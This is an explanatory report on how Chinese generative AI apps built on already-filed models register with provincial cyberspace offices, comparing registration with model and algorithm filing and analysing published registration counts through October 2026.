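# China's provincial registration of generative AI apps built on filed models

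## Where registration fits among China's AI filing rules

Registration (登记) is a procedure for generative AI apps in China that run on somebody else's model. If an app directly calls a model that the national regulator has reviewed, its provider can register the app with its provincial cyberspace office and receive an "online number" (上线编号). By 31 October 2026, provincial offices had registered 955 apps and functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a periodic notice of new entries.

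The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the national internet regulator. Each province has its own cyberspace office, as do cities of provincial rank such as Beijing and Shanghai. A company that runs its own model goes through model filing (备案), which the provincial office reviews first and then the CAC. By the same date, 1,245 services had completed it. Registration, available since 2024, is the lighter route. Both exist alongside an older requirement, algorithm filing (算法备案), which dates from 2022 and also covers algorithms that don't generate content, such as those that rank search results.

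The Chinese terms distinguish filing from registration more reliably than English translations do, because many writers translate 备案 (filing) as "registration." An English headline about "registered" Chinese models is therefore usually about filing.

### Whom the Interim Measures cover

The legal basis for these rules is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government departments issued the Measures on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August.

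Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public are exempt. A bank that gives its own staff a drafting assistant therefore does not have to file anything under these rules. The rules also cover foreign companies that serve Chinese users from abroad, since Article 20 lets the CAC have such a service blocked if it breaks them.

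The Interim Measures do not define "the public", which makes products sold to businesses hard to classify. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, argues that selling a product to a business does not automatically exempt it from the Measures. If the customer offers the product to an open-ended set of people, for example as a customer-service bot, regulators may well treat it as a public service. They may well do the same for a "beta test" with enough users.

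Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI technology to offer generative AI services, including by offering a programmable interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another company's model. The API wording clearly covers a company that sells access to its model. It does not mention a company that buys this access and builds an app on it, but that company fits the general definition because it also uses the technology to offer a service. 解 and 赵 read the definition this way, and warned that a company that calls a third party's API, or wraps an existing AI product in its own, may count as a provider.

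One chatbot can therefore have two providers, the company that runs the model and the company that runs the app, and registration is meant for the app company.

### The public-opinion test and Article 17

The filing duties in Article 17 apply to a service offered to the public only if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", a phrase that Chinese internet regulation used well before generative AI. Providers of such services must carry out a safety assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and complete algorithm filing under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms.

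Neither the Interim Measures nor the 2022 rules explain the phrase. The lawyers 解 and 赵 turned to a 2018 regulation on safety assessments for internet services, which lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, live streaming and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one). It also includes any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can move people to take part in a particular activity. In their experience, regulators read these categories broadly. A service may qualify if it is open to unspecified users or has comment or posting features.

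On that reading, the test excludes little. A public chatbot meets it almost by definition, and a narrow tool such as a recipe generator inside a shopping app could meet it because anyone can download the app. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, found the same breadth in practice, based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. Industry insiders even described cases where regulators included products meant only for business users.

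### Three procedures side by side

Algorithm filing is the simplest of the three. The provider enters its details in the CAC's online system, along with the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a description for publication. The 2022 rules require filing within ten working days after the service starts, so the drafters evidently meant it to record services already running. The CAC has thirty working days to process an entry, but 解 and 赵 say it usually takes two to three months because companies often have to submit more documents.

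Model filing is much more demanding. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, an official guide for local companies, describes the process. The company gets a form from the provincial office, runs its own assessment, and submits its documents with test accounts. The provincial office then checks the documents and tests the model. If the model passes, the office sends the file to the CAC for a second review. If not, the company adjusts the model and tries again.

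Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise contrasted two of their accounts. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many firms now merely file their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts of repeated testing before launch support Sheehan's view, at least for model filing. There is much less documentation of whether provincial offices use registration in the same way.

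The table draws on the Guangzhou guide, the CAC's notice and the regulations themselves.

| | Algorithm filing (算法备案) | Model filing (备案) | Registration (登记) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the provider submits for** | An algorithm, generative or not | A generative AI service and the model behind it | An app or function that directly calls a filed model |
| **Who reviews it** | The CAC, through its online system | The provincial cyberspace office, then the CAC | The provincial cyberspace office |
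| **Resulting number** | Algorithm filing number | Filing number (备案号) | Online number (上线编号) |
| **Legal text** | Article 24 of the 2022 algorithm rules; Article 19 of the 2023 rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated media); Article 17 of the Interim Measures | The safety-assessment duty in Article 17, with CAC notices and practice | CAC notices that invoke the Interim Measures; no article of its own |
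| **In use since** | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |

Unlike the table, the Guangzhou guide gives a single sequence of steps for "filing or registration", ending with the CAC's second review. This sequence probably describes model filing, with registration added to the heading, because the CAC's notice assigns registration to local offices and the guide's final step yields only a filing number. The bureau that published the guide is an industry department and runs neither procedure.

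Registration does not replace algorithm filing. An app provider whose service meets the public-opinion test must still complete the algorithm filing required by Article 17, whatever its model supplier has filed. Sabio (2026) states this explicitly in *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, written for a company that sells help with these procedures. The regulations support the guide, since the deep synthesis rules place the duty on both the service provider and the company supplying the technology. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement for generative products, in which the algorithm is filed with the central CAC and the generative service through the provincial office.

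The CAC also keeps separate lists for generative AI services and deep synthesis algorithms. It published its first list of filed generative AI services on 2 April 2024. Nine days later, it published its fifth list of deep synthesis algorithms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*.

### How the second route appeared

Model filing began in practice before any official text described it. As one of Bit Wise's interviewees put it, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Article 17 called for a safety assessment but did not set one out for generative AI, and in August 2023 解 and 赵 could find no detailed rules on the subject. Bit Wise reports that some lawyers that summer called the new review "security assessment 2.0" because regulators were relying on an existing assessment for new technologies.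 The first approvals, also in August, included chatbots from Baidu, SenseTime and Zhipu AI, according to TechNode's *China now has over 180 LLMs approved for general use* (2024).

App builders did not yet have their own registration process, but the rules already affected them. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT. Its message to developers, which 解 and 赵 quote, cited the deep synthesis rules and a missing licence.

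The CAC's notice of 2 April 2024 included the first public list of filed models. DataGuidance's *China* summarises the notice. The list gave each model's name, the company that filed it, its location and its number, and local offices were to publish new entries for the CAC to compile. The summary mentions apps only in connection with disclosure, since an app already online had to show which filed service it used. It does not mention a separate procedure for the app itself.

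MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) reports the first national count of registrations, from a CAC notice of January 2025: 105 apps or functions registered with local regulators during 2024. Filed services totaled 302, of which 238 were new that year, so 64 had completed model filing before 2024. The registration count includes none from before 2024, since the cumulative total of 435 in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) is the sum of 105 from 2024 and 330 from 2025.

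Available sources do not document the month registration began or which province went first. Shanghai issued an announcement on 30 April 2024, but it covered the acceptance of filings rather than registration (Mok, 2024, *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). Both facts are hard to establish partly because provincial offices posted new entries on their WeChat accounts as they went along, while the CAC updated its national list only occasionally.

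Registration may have been meant to reduce the CAC's workload and companies' compliance costs. A lawyer told Bit Wise in the first half of 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was thinking of sorting them by risk, so that fewer models would need the full review. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline model filing and cut companies' compliance costs. A lighter route for apps built on already reviewed models fits both remarks, although neither mentions registration by name.

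### A procedure without an article of its own

The word 登记 (registration) does not appear in the Interim Measures. Strictly speaking, model filing doesn't either, since the only filing in Article 17 is algorithm filing. The CAC nonetheless presents both procedures as carried out under the Interim Measures. Its November 2026 notice still attaches the April 2024 announcement as its annex.

Read literally, the November 2026 notice does not make registration compulsory, because it says that providers whose services meet the public-opinion test "may" (可) complete filing or registration through their local office. A provider could then argue that it had satisfied Article 17 by assessing its own safety and filing its algorithm, and that no article obliged it to register as well.

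Relying on the argument would be unwise. Han Kun's *汉坤专递* (2026), the law firm's newsletter, advises clients that services meeting the test must carry out a safety assessment and complete either filing or registration. According to Sabio, the CAC's 2026 enforcement campaign lists failure to do so as a target. The word "may" is more naturally read as indicating which office providers should approach, with the duty itself coming from Article 17.

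Articles 3 and 16 of the Interim Measures offer the best textual support for having two tiers. Article 3 commits regulators to supervising generative AI by category and grade, and Article 16 directs the responsible departments to draw up rules or guidelines for doing so. A light procedure for apps and a heavy one for models is a recognisable form of grading. But these articles give only a general mandate and do not define what "directly calls" a filed model means, so a company that has altered the model must ask its provincial office which procedure applies.

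The safety assessment requirement is also unclear for apps that use a filed model. Article 17 does not exempt them from the assessment duty, but the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau tells companies that registration, unlike model filing, does not require a safety assessment report. This difference makes practical sense because the CAC has already examined the model. The safer conclusion is that the app provider must still assess its own service but need not submit that report.

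Registration also places fewer fixed requirements on the regulator than algorithm filing, which has a statutory list of contents and a thirty-day limit. Sabio reports that registration has no uniform national checklist or statutory processing time, and that provincial offices set their own forms and tests. Lawyers similarly told Bit Wise in 2024 that the model filing process could differ from one company to the next and change within three months.

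The same looseness allowed provincial offices to open the route without any amendment to the Interim Measures, within a year of the Measures' first full year in force. The CAC could narrow the route just as easily by rewording a notice, and a company that has built its product around a filed model could cite no article against the change.

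## Which apps qualify and how they register

Under the CAC's periodic notices, an app or function qualifies for registration if it directly calls the capability of a filed model "through an API or other means". The CAC has used this wording since at least the end of 2024, when it appeared in the notice that Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* summarises. Because the test covers functions as well as apps, a chat assistant inside a booking app can need its own registration even though the app is not mainly about AI.

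Local authorities also require that the app serve the public in mainland China and meet the public-opinion test, two conditions that come from the Interim Measures. The Guangzhou guide includes both. *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, by 李 and 徐, two lawyers at the firm Guantao, reports nearly identical wording from the Shanghai regulator.

"Directly calls" has no official definition, so lawyers have tried to make the test usable. *企业AI备案了吗* (朱 and 吕, 2026), an article from the law firm Jincheng Tongda, reduces it to three questions: whether the product directly calls a filed model, whether the company only applies that model and has not formed a model capability that it controls itself, and whether it offers a specific application or the model service itself. A company that resells access to a filed model as a general-purpose API is offering something close to a model service, so it could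 not safely assume that registration is enough.

### From the form to the online number

A company first contacts the cyberspace office of the province where it has its registered address. The office supplies a form, and the company then prepares its documents, tests its own product and sets up accounts so that officials can try it. Guangdong runs a telephone line for questions about filing and registration.

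The clearest description of the later steps comes from *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* by 崔, 范, 魏 and colleagues (2026), a free, unofficial guide written by practitioners. As in model filing, the provincial office checks the documents and tests the product, and a company that fails can make changes and resubmit. If the app passes, the office reports to the CAC and the company receives its online number.

The table compares the documents that 崔 and colleagues list for each procedure.

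| | Model filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|
| **Form** | Covers the model's development, the service, its safeguards and the safety assessment | Covers the model called, the service, its safeguards and a safety assessment, with a voluntary commitment |
| **Safety assessment report** | Required | Not required |
| **Evidence about the model** | Sources and size of the training data, and the rules for labelling it | A statement about the filed model the app calls, with proof |
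| **User documents** | Service agreement, including privacy terms | Service agreement and privacy policy |
| **Safety management rules** | Safety measures form part of the assessment report | Required, with a chapter on intercepting illegal content |
| **Blocked keywords** | Required | Required |
| **Test questions** | Required | Required |
| **Access for officials** | Test accounts | Test accounts and the API |

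Blocked keywords are terms that the product intercepts. The test questions check whether the product refuses the requests it must refuse without also refusing harmless ones.

Applicants are exempt from the safety assessment report, but the registration form has its own safety assessment section. 崔 and colleagues also tell applicants to carry out an internal assessment before they submit anything.

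Apart from that exemption, the Guangzhou guide gives one list for both procedures. The list therefore includes details of the training data and the rules for labelling it, which a company that only calls an API will not normally have. The practitioners' list for registration omits the labelling rules and includes proof of the supplier's filing, which fits the criterion better. The Guangzhou list also includes API details and two kinds of test account, one with the company's additional moderation on and one with it off. Officials can presumably compare the two to see how much the product depends on its filters.

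### Who takes the final decision

The last of the shared steps in the Guangzhou guide is a CAC review, but the CAC's own notices leave registration to local offices. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025) reports this division of work from the November 2025 notice, and 朱 and 吕 quote it as wording the CAC has repeated in successive notices.

The practitioners' account may explain the mismatch. 崔 and colleagues write that when a company files a model, the CAC convenes experts, consults the industry and police authorities, and tests the model again. For registration, they describe only the provincial office doing its own tests and then reporting upwards. They also tell companies in Guangdong to file a self-developed or fine-tuned model with the CAC, but to register an app that calls a third party's API with the provincial office. Most likely, the province decides and the CAC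 notes the decision, perhaps for its national list.

A subsidy scheme in Hangzhou's West Lake district is consistent with this. It pays companies up to RMB 500,000 for filing a model with the CAC and up to RMB 100,000 for filing one with the Zhejiang office. Since every model filing ends with the CAC, the smaller award is presumably for registration, despite its wording.

The Guangzhou document is weak evidence on this point. It still contains an editor's comment, and its description of the review steps runs together alternative names for the same regulator, apparently because of unresolved tracked changes. An applicant in Guangdong should still ask whether the provincial office waits for a reply from Beijing before issuing the number, because the answer affects the launch date.

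### Differences between provinces

There is much more public detail on how provinces handle model filing than on how they handle registration. 崔 and colleagues describe five filing procedures, and they differ most at the beginning:

- Beijing sends out a preliminary form by email, puts the applicant in a queue and tests the model on site. Only then does it hand over the actual filing form.
- Guangdong also holds a test on site first, and expects two or three people from the product, compliance and algorithm teams to attend.
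- Zhejiang takes test accounts, electronic documents and a disc for comment before it accepts the stamped version.
- Shanghai and Jiangsu provide the form after a first contact, with no preliminary test mentioned. In Shanghai the company can send a description of the model and a technical plan for the office to look at.

Guangdong's document requirements are also unusually specific. A filing must include at least 10,000 blocked keywords across 17 categories of risk, with at least 200 in each. The test questions must cover 31 categories, and the company must provide ten accounts with safety filters and ten without.

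It is unclear how much of this applies to registration. The same offices run both procedures, so an office that tests models before accepting documents might well do the same with apps. Sabio reports that some authorities ask for preliminary information or testing, but does not name them. A company registering a hotel chatbot in Guangdong should ask whether the 10,000-keyword minimum applies to it.

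There are also no reliable figures on how long registration takes. Sabio advises companies to allow several weeks to several months, including preparation and corrections, but doesn't break this down by province. The guide by 崔 and colleagues allots five months to data work, training and adjustment before a company submits a model for filing. An app builder skips most of that work, so much of the time saved probably comes before anything is submitted to the regulator.

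Provinces and cities also offer different amounts of money for the two procedures. Most of the local schemes that 崔 and colleagues collected reward model filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district also rewards registration, up to a combined RMB 5 million per company. Other districts subsidise access to models, which makes it cheaper to build on someone else's model. Futian in Shenzhen covers up to 30% of what a qualifying company pays for a filed model, including API fees, with a limit of RMB 500,000 a year.

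### Why the review is lighter

Model filing mostly examines features of the model that stay the same when another company calls it. The safety assessment report has to follow GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services that took effect in November 2025. According to 崔 and colleagues, the company has to account for the sources, scale and legality of its training data, and for the people who labelled it and the accuracy of their work. It then has to assess the model's output for unlawful content, discrimination, intellectual property infringement and unreliable answers, as well as how often the model refuses to answer.

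According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), the standard also covers testing for hidden backdoors, separating the training environment from the one that serves users, and letting users decide whether the company may train on their prompts. It calls for a new assessment after a material update to the model.

Repeating the model's filing review for every app would make little sense. If a hundred companies call the same model, the regulator would learn nothing new by reviewing its training data for each one, and most of the applicants could not answer the questions anyway. 朱 and 吕 describe registration as based on the earlier filing. The local office can concentrate on who runs the app, which model it calls, what it offers and how the company meets its own safety responsibilities.

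A model can behave differently from one app to another because the app company writes the instructions the model receives, chooses the documents it works from and decides who may use it. For example, a travel assistant might collect passport numbers that users paste into the chat, which no review of the underlying model would have considered. According to 朱 and 吕, the company that runs an app is responsible for content safety, personal information and complaints at the app level. They describe a local inspection in which a company had assumed that its supplier's filing covered its own product, and regulators told it to complete the procedure.

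Because of these responsibilities, the provincial office still asks for keywords, test questions and a working account. Sabio warns that officials can ask further questions or reject the app if the version they test doesn't have the controls described in the documents.

The lighter review also depends on the app using the model that the CAC examined. This can be hard to establish because a single brand may cover several models or versions with separate filings, and the name on the CAC's list may differ from the commercial one. Sabio recommends checking the exact entry and getting written confirmation from the supplier. It also recommends a contract that obliges the supplier to help with regulators' questions and to give notice if the model or its filing changes. The advice is sensible despite Sabio's commercial interest, because applicants have to prove that the model they call has been filed.

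### One travel assistant, five designs

Suppose a travel company wants to add a public chat assistant to its booking app to suggest itineraries and answer questions about refunds. The assistant meets the public-opinion test, so the route depends on the model and what the company does with it.

| Design | Likely route | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a filed model unchanged | Registration | The CAC's criterion |
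| Adds a document knowledge base | Usually registration | Practitioners' reading |
| Fine-tunes the model | Usually model filing | Practitioners' reading, with no official threshold |
| Hosts an open-weight model itself | Usually model filing | Practitioners' reading, less settled if the developer has filed the model |
| Calls an unfiled foreign model | Registration unavailable | Follows from the CAC's criterion |

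The CAC's wording plainly covers apps that call a filed model without changing it. The company can still write standing instructions ("recommend only hotels we sell"), arrange several calls in sequence or set the format of the answers. 朱 and 吕 think that ordinary design work of this kind does not in itself take an app outside that wording.

To answer refund questions, the assistant needs the company's own policies. Apps usually handle this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), searching a collection of documents and sending the relevant passages to the model along with the user's question. This does not change the model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training, so 朱 and 吕 treat an ordinary knowledge base like prompt design. Sabio is slightly more cautious and expects registration in many cases, depending on the architecture and the local office's view. The lawyers' reading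 is closer to the criterion, since the app is still sending a request to a filed model. But the model's original review did not cover the documents, so the company should describe them in its application.

Practitioners differ on whether a company that fine-tunes a filed model can still register its app or must file. Fine-tuning means training the model further, for example on thousands of past customer conversations, which changes its weights. 崔 and colleagues say a company must file if it fine-tunes a filed model and offers the result to the public. They list the belief that registration is still enough among companies' common mistakes. 朱 and 吕 look at the degree of change, including whether the weights have changed and whether the model's abilities have changed materially. They also consider whether the company controls the model independently and who is responsible for its output. They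 note that no public rule sets a numerical threshold.

The two approaches could lead to different results when a supplier lightly adjusts a model on its own platform. The weights would change, but the travel company would not control the model. Until the CAC says more, the stricter reading is better to plan around. A company that prepares for registration and then learns that it must file will have no safety assessment report and possibly no records of its training data.

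Instead of paying for an API, the company could download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, and run it on its own servers. 朱 and 吕 expect the company to have to file the model if nobody has filed it and the company offers it to the public under its own name. Sabio applies the filing requirement more broadly, to any independent deployment of an open-source model.

A company running an exact copy of a model that its developer has already filed could argue that this is one of the "other means" of calling a filed model's capability. The argument has some basis, but the CAC reviewed a service that included the developer's safeguards, and a downloaded copy may run without them. The travel company would also control the copy, which 朱 and 吕 count as a sign that filing applies. It should ask the provincial office for its view before buying servers.

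An app that calls a foreign model not filed in China cannot be registered, however simple the app is. 朱 and 吕 note that an API is only a technical means of access, and the criterion also requires the model it connects to to be filed. Full filing remains possible in principle, but Sabio expects it to require extensive technical evidence and cooperation from the overseas developer. Launching without registration or filing is risky even for a very small operator. 李 and 徐 recount that in the first half of 2024, regulators in Chongqing ordered a local studio to shut down a ChatGPT service it had launched without a safety assessment. Sabio considers it most practical for most foreign companies to run the Chinese version through a Chinese entity on an already filed model, and then register the app.

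## What the published registration lists show

By 31 October 2026, China had about nine times as many registered apps as at the end of 2024. Almost a quarter of them were registered in September and October 2026.

### Who publishes what

A provincial office's WeChat announcement is usually one sentence and a picture. On 3 August 2026, for example, the Shanghai office announced 11 new registrations and a total of 211. The 界面新闻 report *上海市新增11款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) repeats the sentence and reproduces the table of apps as an image. A text search won't find an app whose name appears only in an image, so checking for a particular app can mean opening the posts one by one. The offices announce filings in separate posts with almost the same wording, and only the word 备案 (filing) or 登记 (registration) shows which list has grown.

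Notices from the Cyberspace Administration of China covered a quarter at a time in early 2025 and have covered about two months at a time since that summer. In 2026 they have usually appeared ten to twenty days after the period ends. The November notice gives totals for both filing and registration, but its annex lists only filed services.

The research firm Trivium China collected the CAC's records in a spreadsheet in April 2025. According to its *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, each entry the CAC had released gave a number, an approval date, and the tool's name, owner and province. Some entries also had a short description, the intended type of customer and the app that contained the tool. None of these fields identifies the underlying model.

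The spreadsheet almost certainly includes registered apps, because its 505 records for generative AI services, as opposed to algorithms, exactly match the combined total of 346 filed services and 159 registered apps at the end of March 2025. The figure for filed services comes from CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025). MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) gives a June total of 233 registrations, 74 of them added since March, which leaves 159 at the end of March.

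Users can find out which model an app calls by looking in the app itself, where the provider has to display the model's name.

### Growth since 2024

The table gives the cumulative totals from the CAC's notices.

| Cut-off date | Filed services | Registered apps and functions | Registered per 100 filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 | 35 |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 | 53 |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 306 | 50 |
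| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 | 58 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | 60 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 | 61 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | 66 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | 77 |

MLex and GMT8 Press reported the 2025 totals. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives the February figures. 第一财经 reported the June and August figures in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

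The change of pace is easier to see in the number of new entries. The figures for November–December and March–April are differences between published totals.

| Period | New filings | New registrations |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2025 | 137 | 129 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 |

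New registrations in September–October 2026 were about three-quarters higher than in November–December 2025. They were up almost fivefold from January–February 2026, but that comparison exaggerates the growth because those two months followed a busy end to 2025 and included the Lunar New Year holiday.

New filings hardly changed between May and October, while new registrations more than tripled. A general boom in AI products, or faster review at every stage, would probably have raised both.

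### Possible reasons for the rise

The CAC's notices don't explain the increase, so what follows is inference.

The CAC's 2026 enforcement campaign is one plausible reason registrations rose more than filings. A company with an unregistered app already online can register it much faster than a company with an unfiled model can complete a filing.

The number of filed services grew by more than half between February and October, which gave companies more models to choose from. This growth was steady, so it doesn't explain a sudden jump in the autumn.

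Subsidies may have encouraged registrations in some places. Shanghai offers "model vouchers" towards the cost of calling another company's model through an API (上海市经济信息化委, *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*, 2026). The scheme covers fields such as finance, education, healthcare and tourism, where companies are more likely to use a model than to build one. But Shanghai's registrations have grown at a fairly steady pace, from 224 on 31 August (界面, *上海市新增13款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026) to 264 on 9 November (界面, *上海市新增5款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务*, 2026).

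Beijing's office, by contrast, added 51 registrations on 18 September, which brought its total to 246, as 界面's *北京市新增51款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports. Two months later it added 106 at once and reached 352, according to 第一财经's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Together, the two batches increased Beijing's total by 80%.

Part of the national surge may therefore be a backlog that one office cleared in the autumn. How much is unclear, because the national count stops on 31 October and Beijing announced its larger batch on 19 November. If the office completed all 106 registrations by the end of October, they make up nearly half of the 224 new ones in the CAC's notice. If it completed them later, they will appear in the next notice. That notice, covering November and December, should help show whether the faster pace has lasted.

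### Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong

Each office chooses its own announcement dates, so the latest provincial totals are not directly comparable. The totals from mid-September 2026 are more comparable because Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong all published theirs within four days.

| | Registered, mid-September 2026 | Registered, latest total | Filed services |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beijing** | 246 (18 September) | 352 (19 November) | 319 (24 September) |
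| **Shanghai** | 236 (17 September) | 264 (9 November) | 205 (9 September) |
| **Guangdong** | 101 (15 September) | 108 (20 October) | 230 (11 November) |

Shanghai's September total comes from 第一财经's *上海市新增12款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) and Guangdong's from 证券时报's *广东省新增23款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务*. Guangdong's latest registration figures are in 证券时报's *广东省新增7款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务*, and its latest filing figures are in 第一财经's *广东省新增3款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

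Beijing's lead is recent. Before the 18 September batch, its announced total was 195, well behind Shanghai's. Guangdong's total was only 47 on 20 April but more than doubled over the next six months.

The three offices together had 583 registrations in mid-September. The national total was 731 at the end of August and 955 at the end of October, so their share was between about 61% and 80%. The figures show where providers are based, which may be only weakly related to where people use the apps.

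Shanghai has more registered apps than filed services, while Guangdong has about twice as many filed services as registered apps. Guangdong's companies may be more inclined to build or adapt their own models. Its office may also be slower or stricter with apps, but this can't be determined from the published counts, which leave out pending and rejected applications.

### What kinds of companies register

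The text of the announcements doesn't sort registered apps by industry. Beijing has published such a breakdown, but only for filed models. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) counts 201 filed models in early January, 121 general-purpose and 80 for particular industries. For registered apps, it gives only a total of 147. It also puts the city's combined filings and registrations at 35% of the national total, although its own numbers come to about 29% of the CAC's totals for the end of 2025.

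The breakdown is more useful for the dispute over how fine-tuned models are treated. Of Beijing's 201 filed models, 109 were fine-tuned versions of already filed models, and companies had developed the other 92 independently. Full filing is evidently a common route for fine-tuned models in Beijing, which supports the stricter reading. The registration list therefore covers only some of the companies that build on other people's models.

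Trivium China's spreadsheet is the closest source for a rough breakdown by industry. It is an imperfect substitute because most of its entries are algorithm filings, and the analyst used an AI model to assign the sectors and then checked a sample of 500. More than half of the entries were general-purpose or audio-visual tools. The rest included 222 in education, 203 in health, 151 in e-commerce, 132 in finance, and 115 in government and legal services.

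Many of the tools belong to companies whose main business isn't AI. IKEA has a feature in its shopping app that compares products and summarises reviews. GE Healthcare has a tool that answers doctors' and engineers' questions about equipment manuals. Both entries have algorithm filing numbers, so they aren't evidence that either company has registered an app. But a company could register functions like these if it built them on a filed model.

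Banks and insurers may become more common on the lists. 证券时报 reported that in September 2026 Shanghai's financial regulator proposed a pilot in which financial institutions would gradually offer large-model services directly to customers. The regulator wants to connect the pilot with the cyberspace offices' filing and registration procedures. The proposal came too late to explain much of the autumn increase.

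The well-known names in press coverage usually come from the filing list. In July 2025, MLex reported on newly filed services and named the delivery company Shunfeng, the phone and car maker Xiaomi and a subsidiary of the video platform Douyin. Apple's AI features for the iPhone appeared in a Shanghai filing batch in July 2026, according to a headline in 第一财经's *北京市新增2款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

### What the counts leave out

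Each registration counts once, however many users the app has. China had more than 700 million users of generative AI by mid-2026, according to a survey reported by 证券时报, but neither list shows which services they use. An entry shows that the provider completed the procedure, not how well the app answers questions.

The totals probably include apps that no longer exist. In each 2026 notice with published figures, the new total equals the previous total plus the new registrations, with nothing subtracted for closures. The total of 955 is therefore probably the number of registrations ever completed. The number of companies is likely lower, because one company can register several functions.

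Unregistered apps are missing as well, and the lists give no indication of how many of them should have registered.

### "Registration" in English reports and datasets

English-language sources sometimes confuse filing with registration, even within a single article. A CGTN headline describes 346 services as "registered", but the article's first sentence correctly says they had been filed. The Beijing Municipal Government uses "registered" for both filed models and registered apps. Bit Wise translates 算法备案, the separate algorithm filing, as "algorithm registrations".

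In July 2025, MLex reversed the two terms, describing 439 filed services as "registered" and 233 registered apps as "recorded". By January 2026 it was using "filing" and "registration" as this report does. When a source omits the Chinese term, the safest check is to compare its number with the CAC's totals for that date.

The same problem affects datasets. Trivium China counted 3,739 generative tools in April 2025, several times the CAC's totals for filed services and registered apps. The count is higher because it includes 3,234 filings of deep synthesis algorithms, which make up 86% of the dataset. The other 505 records are for generative AI and, judging by the totals, appear to combine filed services and registered apps. If so, registered apps make up only about 4% of the dataset.

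Trivium China's analyst acknowledged simplifying the legal differences for a general audience and warned that the data probably contained some duplicates. Others can easily omit that warning when they reuse the figures. Most of the 3,739 entries are algorithm filings, which can follow a service's launch, but Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry* presents all the entries as a single registry that every public generative AI service must join before launch.

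The CAC's own totals rose by 44 filed services and 54 registered apps in the first quarter of 2025, or about 33 a month for the two procedures together. Trivium China's estimate was much higher, at 250 to 300 new tools approved by the CAC each month in early 2025.

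## Duties after launch and enforcement

An app must display its online number once it has one. Under the CAC's November 2026 notice, apps and functions already online must state which filed or registered service they use, either in a prominent place or on the product's detail page, and give the model's name and the filing number or online number.

The wording doesn't make entirely clear which number a registered app should show, because the filing number belongs to the model and the online number to the app. 千龙网's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reproduces a Beijing announcement that mentions only the filing number, probably because it is about newly filed services. Showing both numbers is the safe choice.

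This duty comes from the notices. The closest provisions in the Interim Measures are more general. Article 4 requires providers to make their services more transparent, and Article 10 requires them to publish who the service is for and what it is meant to do.

### Labelling AI-generated content

The Beijing announcement also repeats the requirement in the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content (*人工智能生成合成内容标识办法*) that apps label what they generate. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025 along with a mandatory national standard, according to *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* (2026), a letter from the Shanghai regulator 上海市市场监督管理局 to a member of the city's legislature.

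Providers have to add two kinds of label. A visible label uses text, sound or graphics to show users that AI made the content. A hidden label in the file's metadata records details such as the provider's name or code and a content number, as Han Kun explains. If users can export content, the exported file needs a visible label too. The travel assistant from the earlier example would need a label in the chat window and another in any itinerary that users download.

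An app company can't leave all of these duties to its model supplier. The supplier returns text or an image, but the app company decides how users see it and in what form they can save it.

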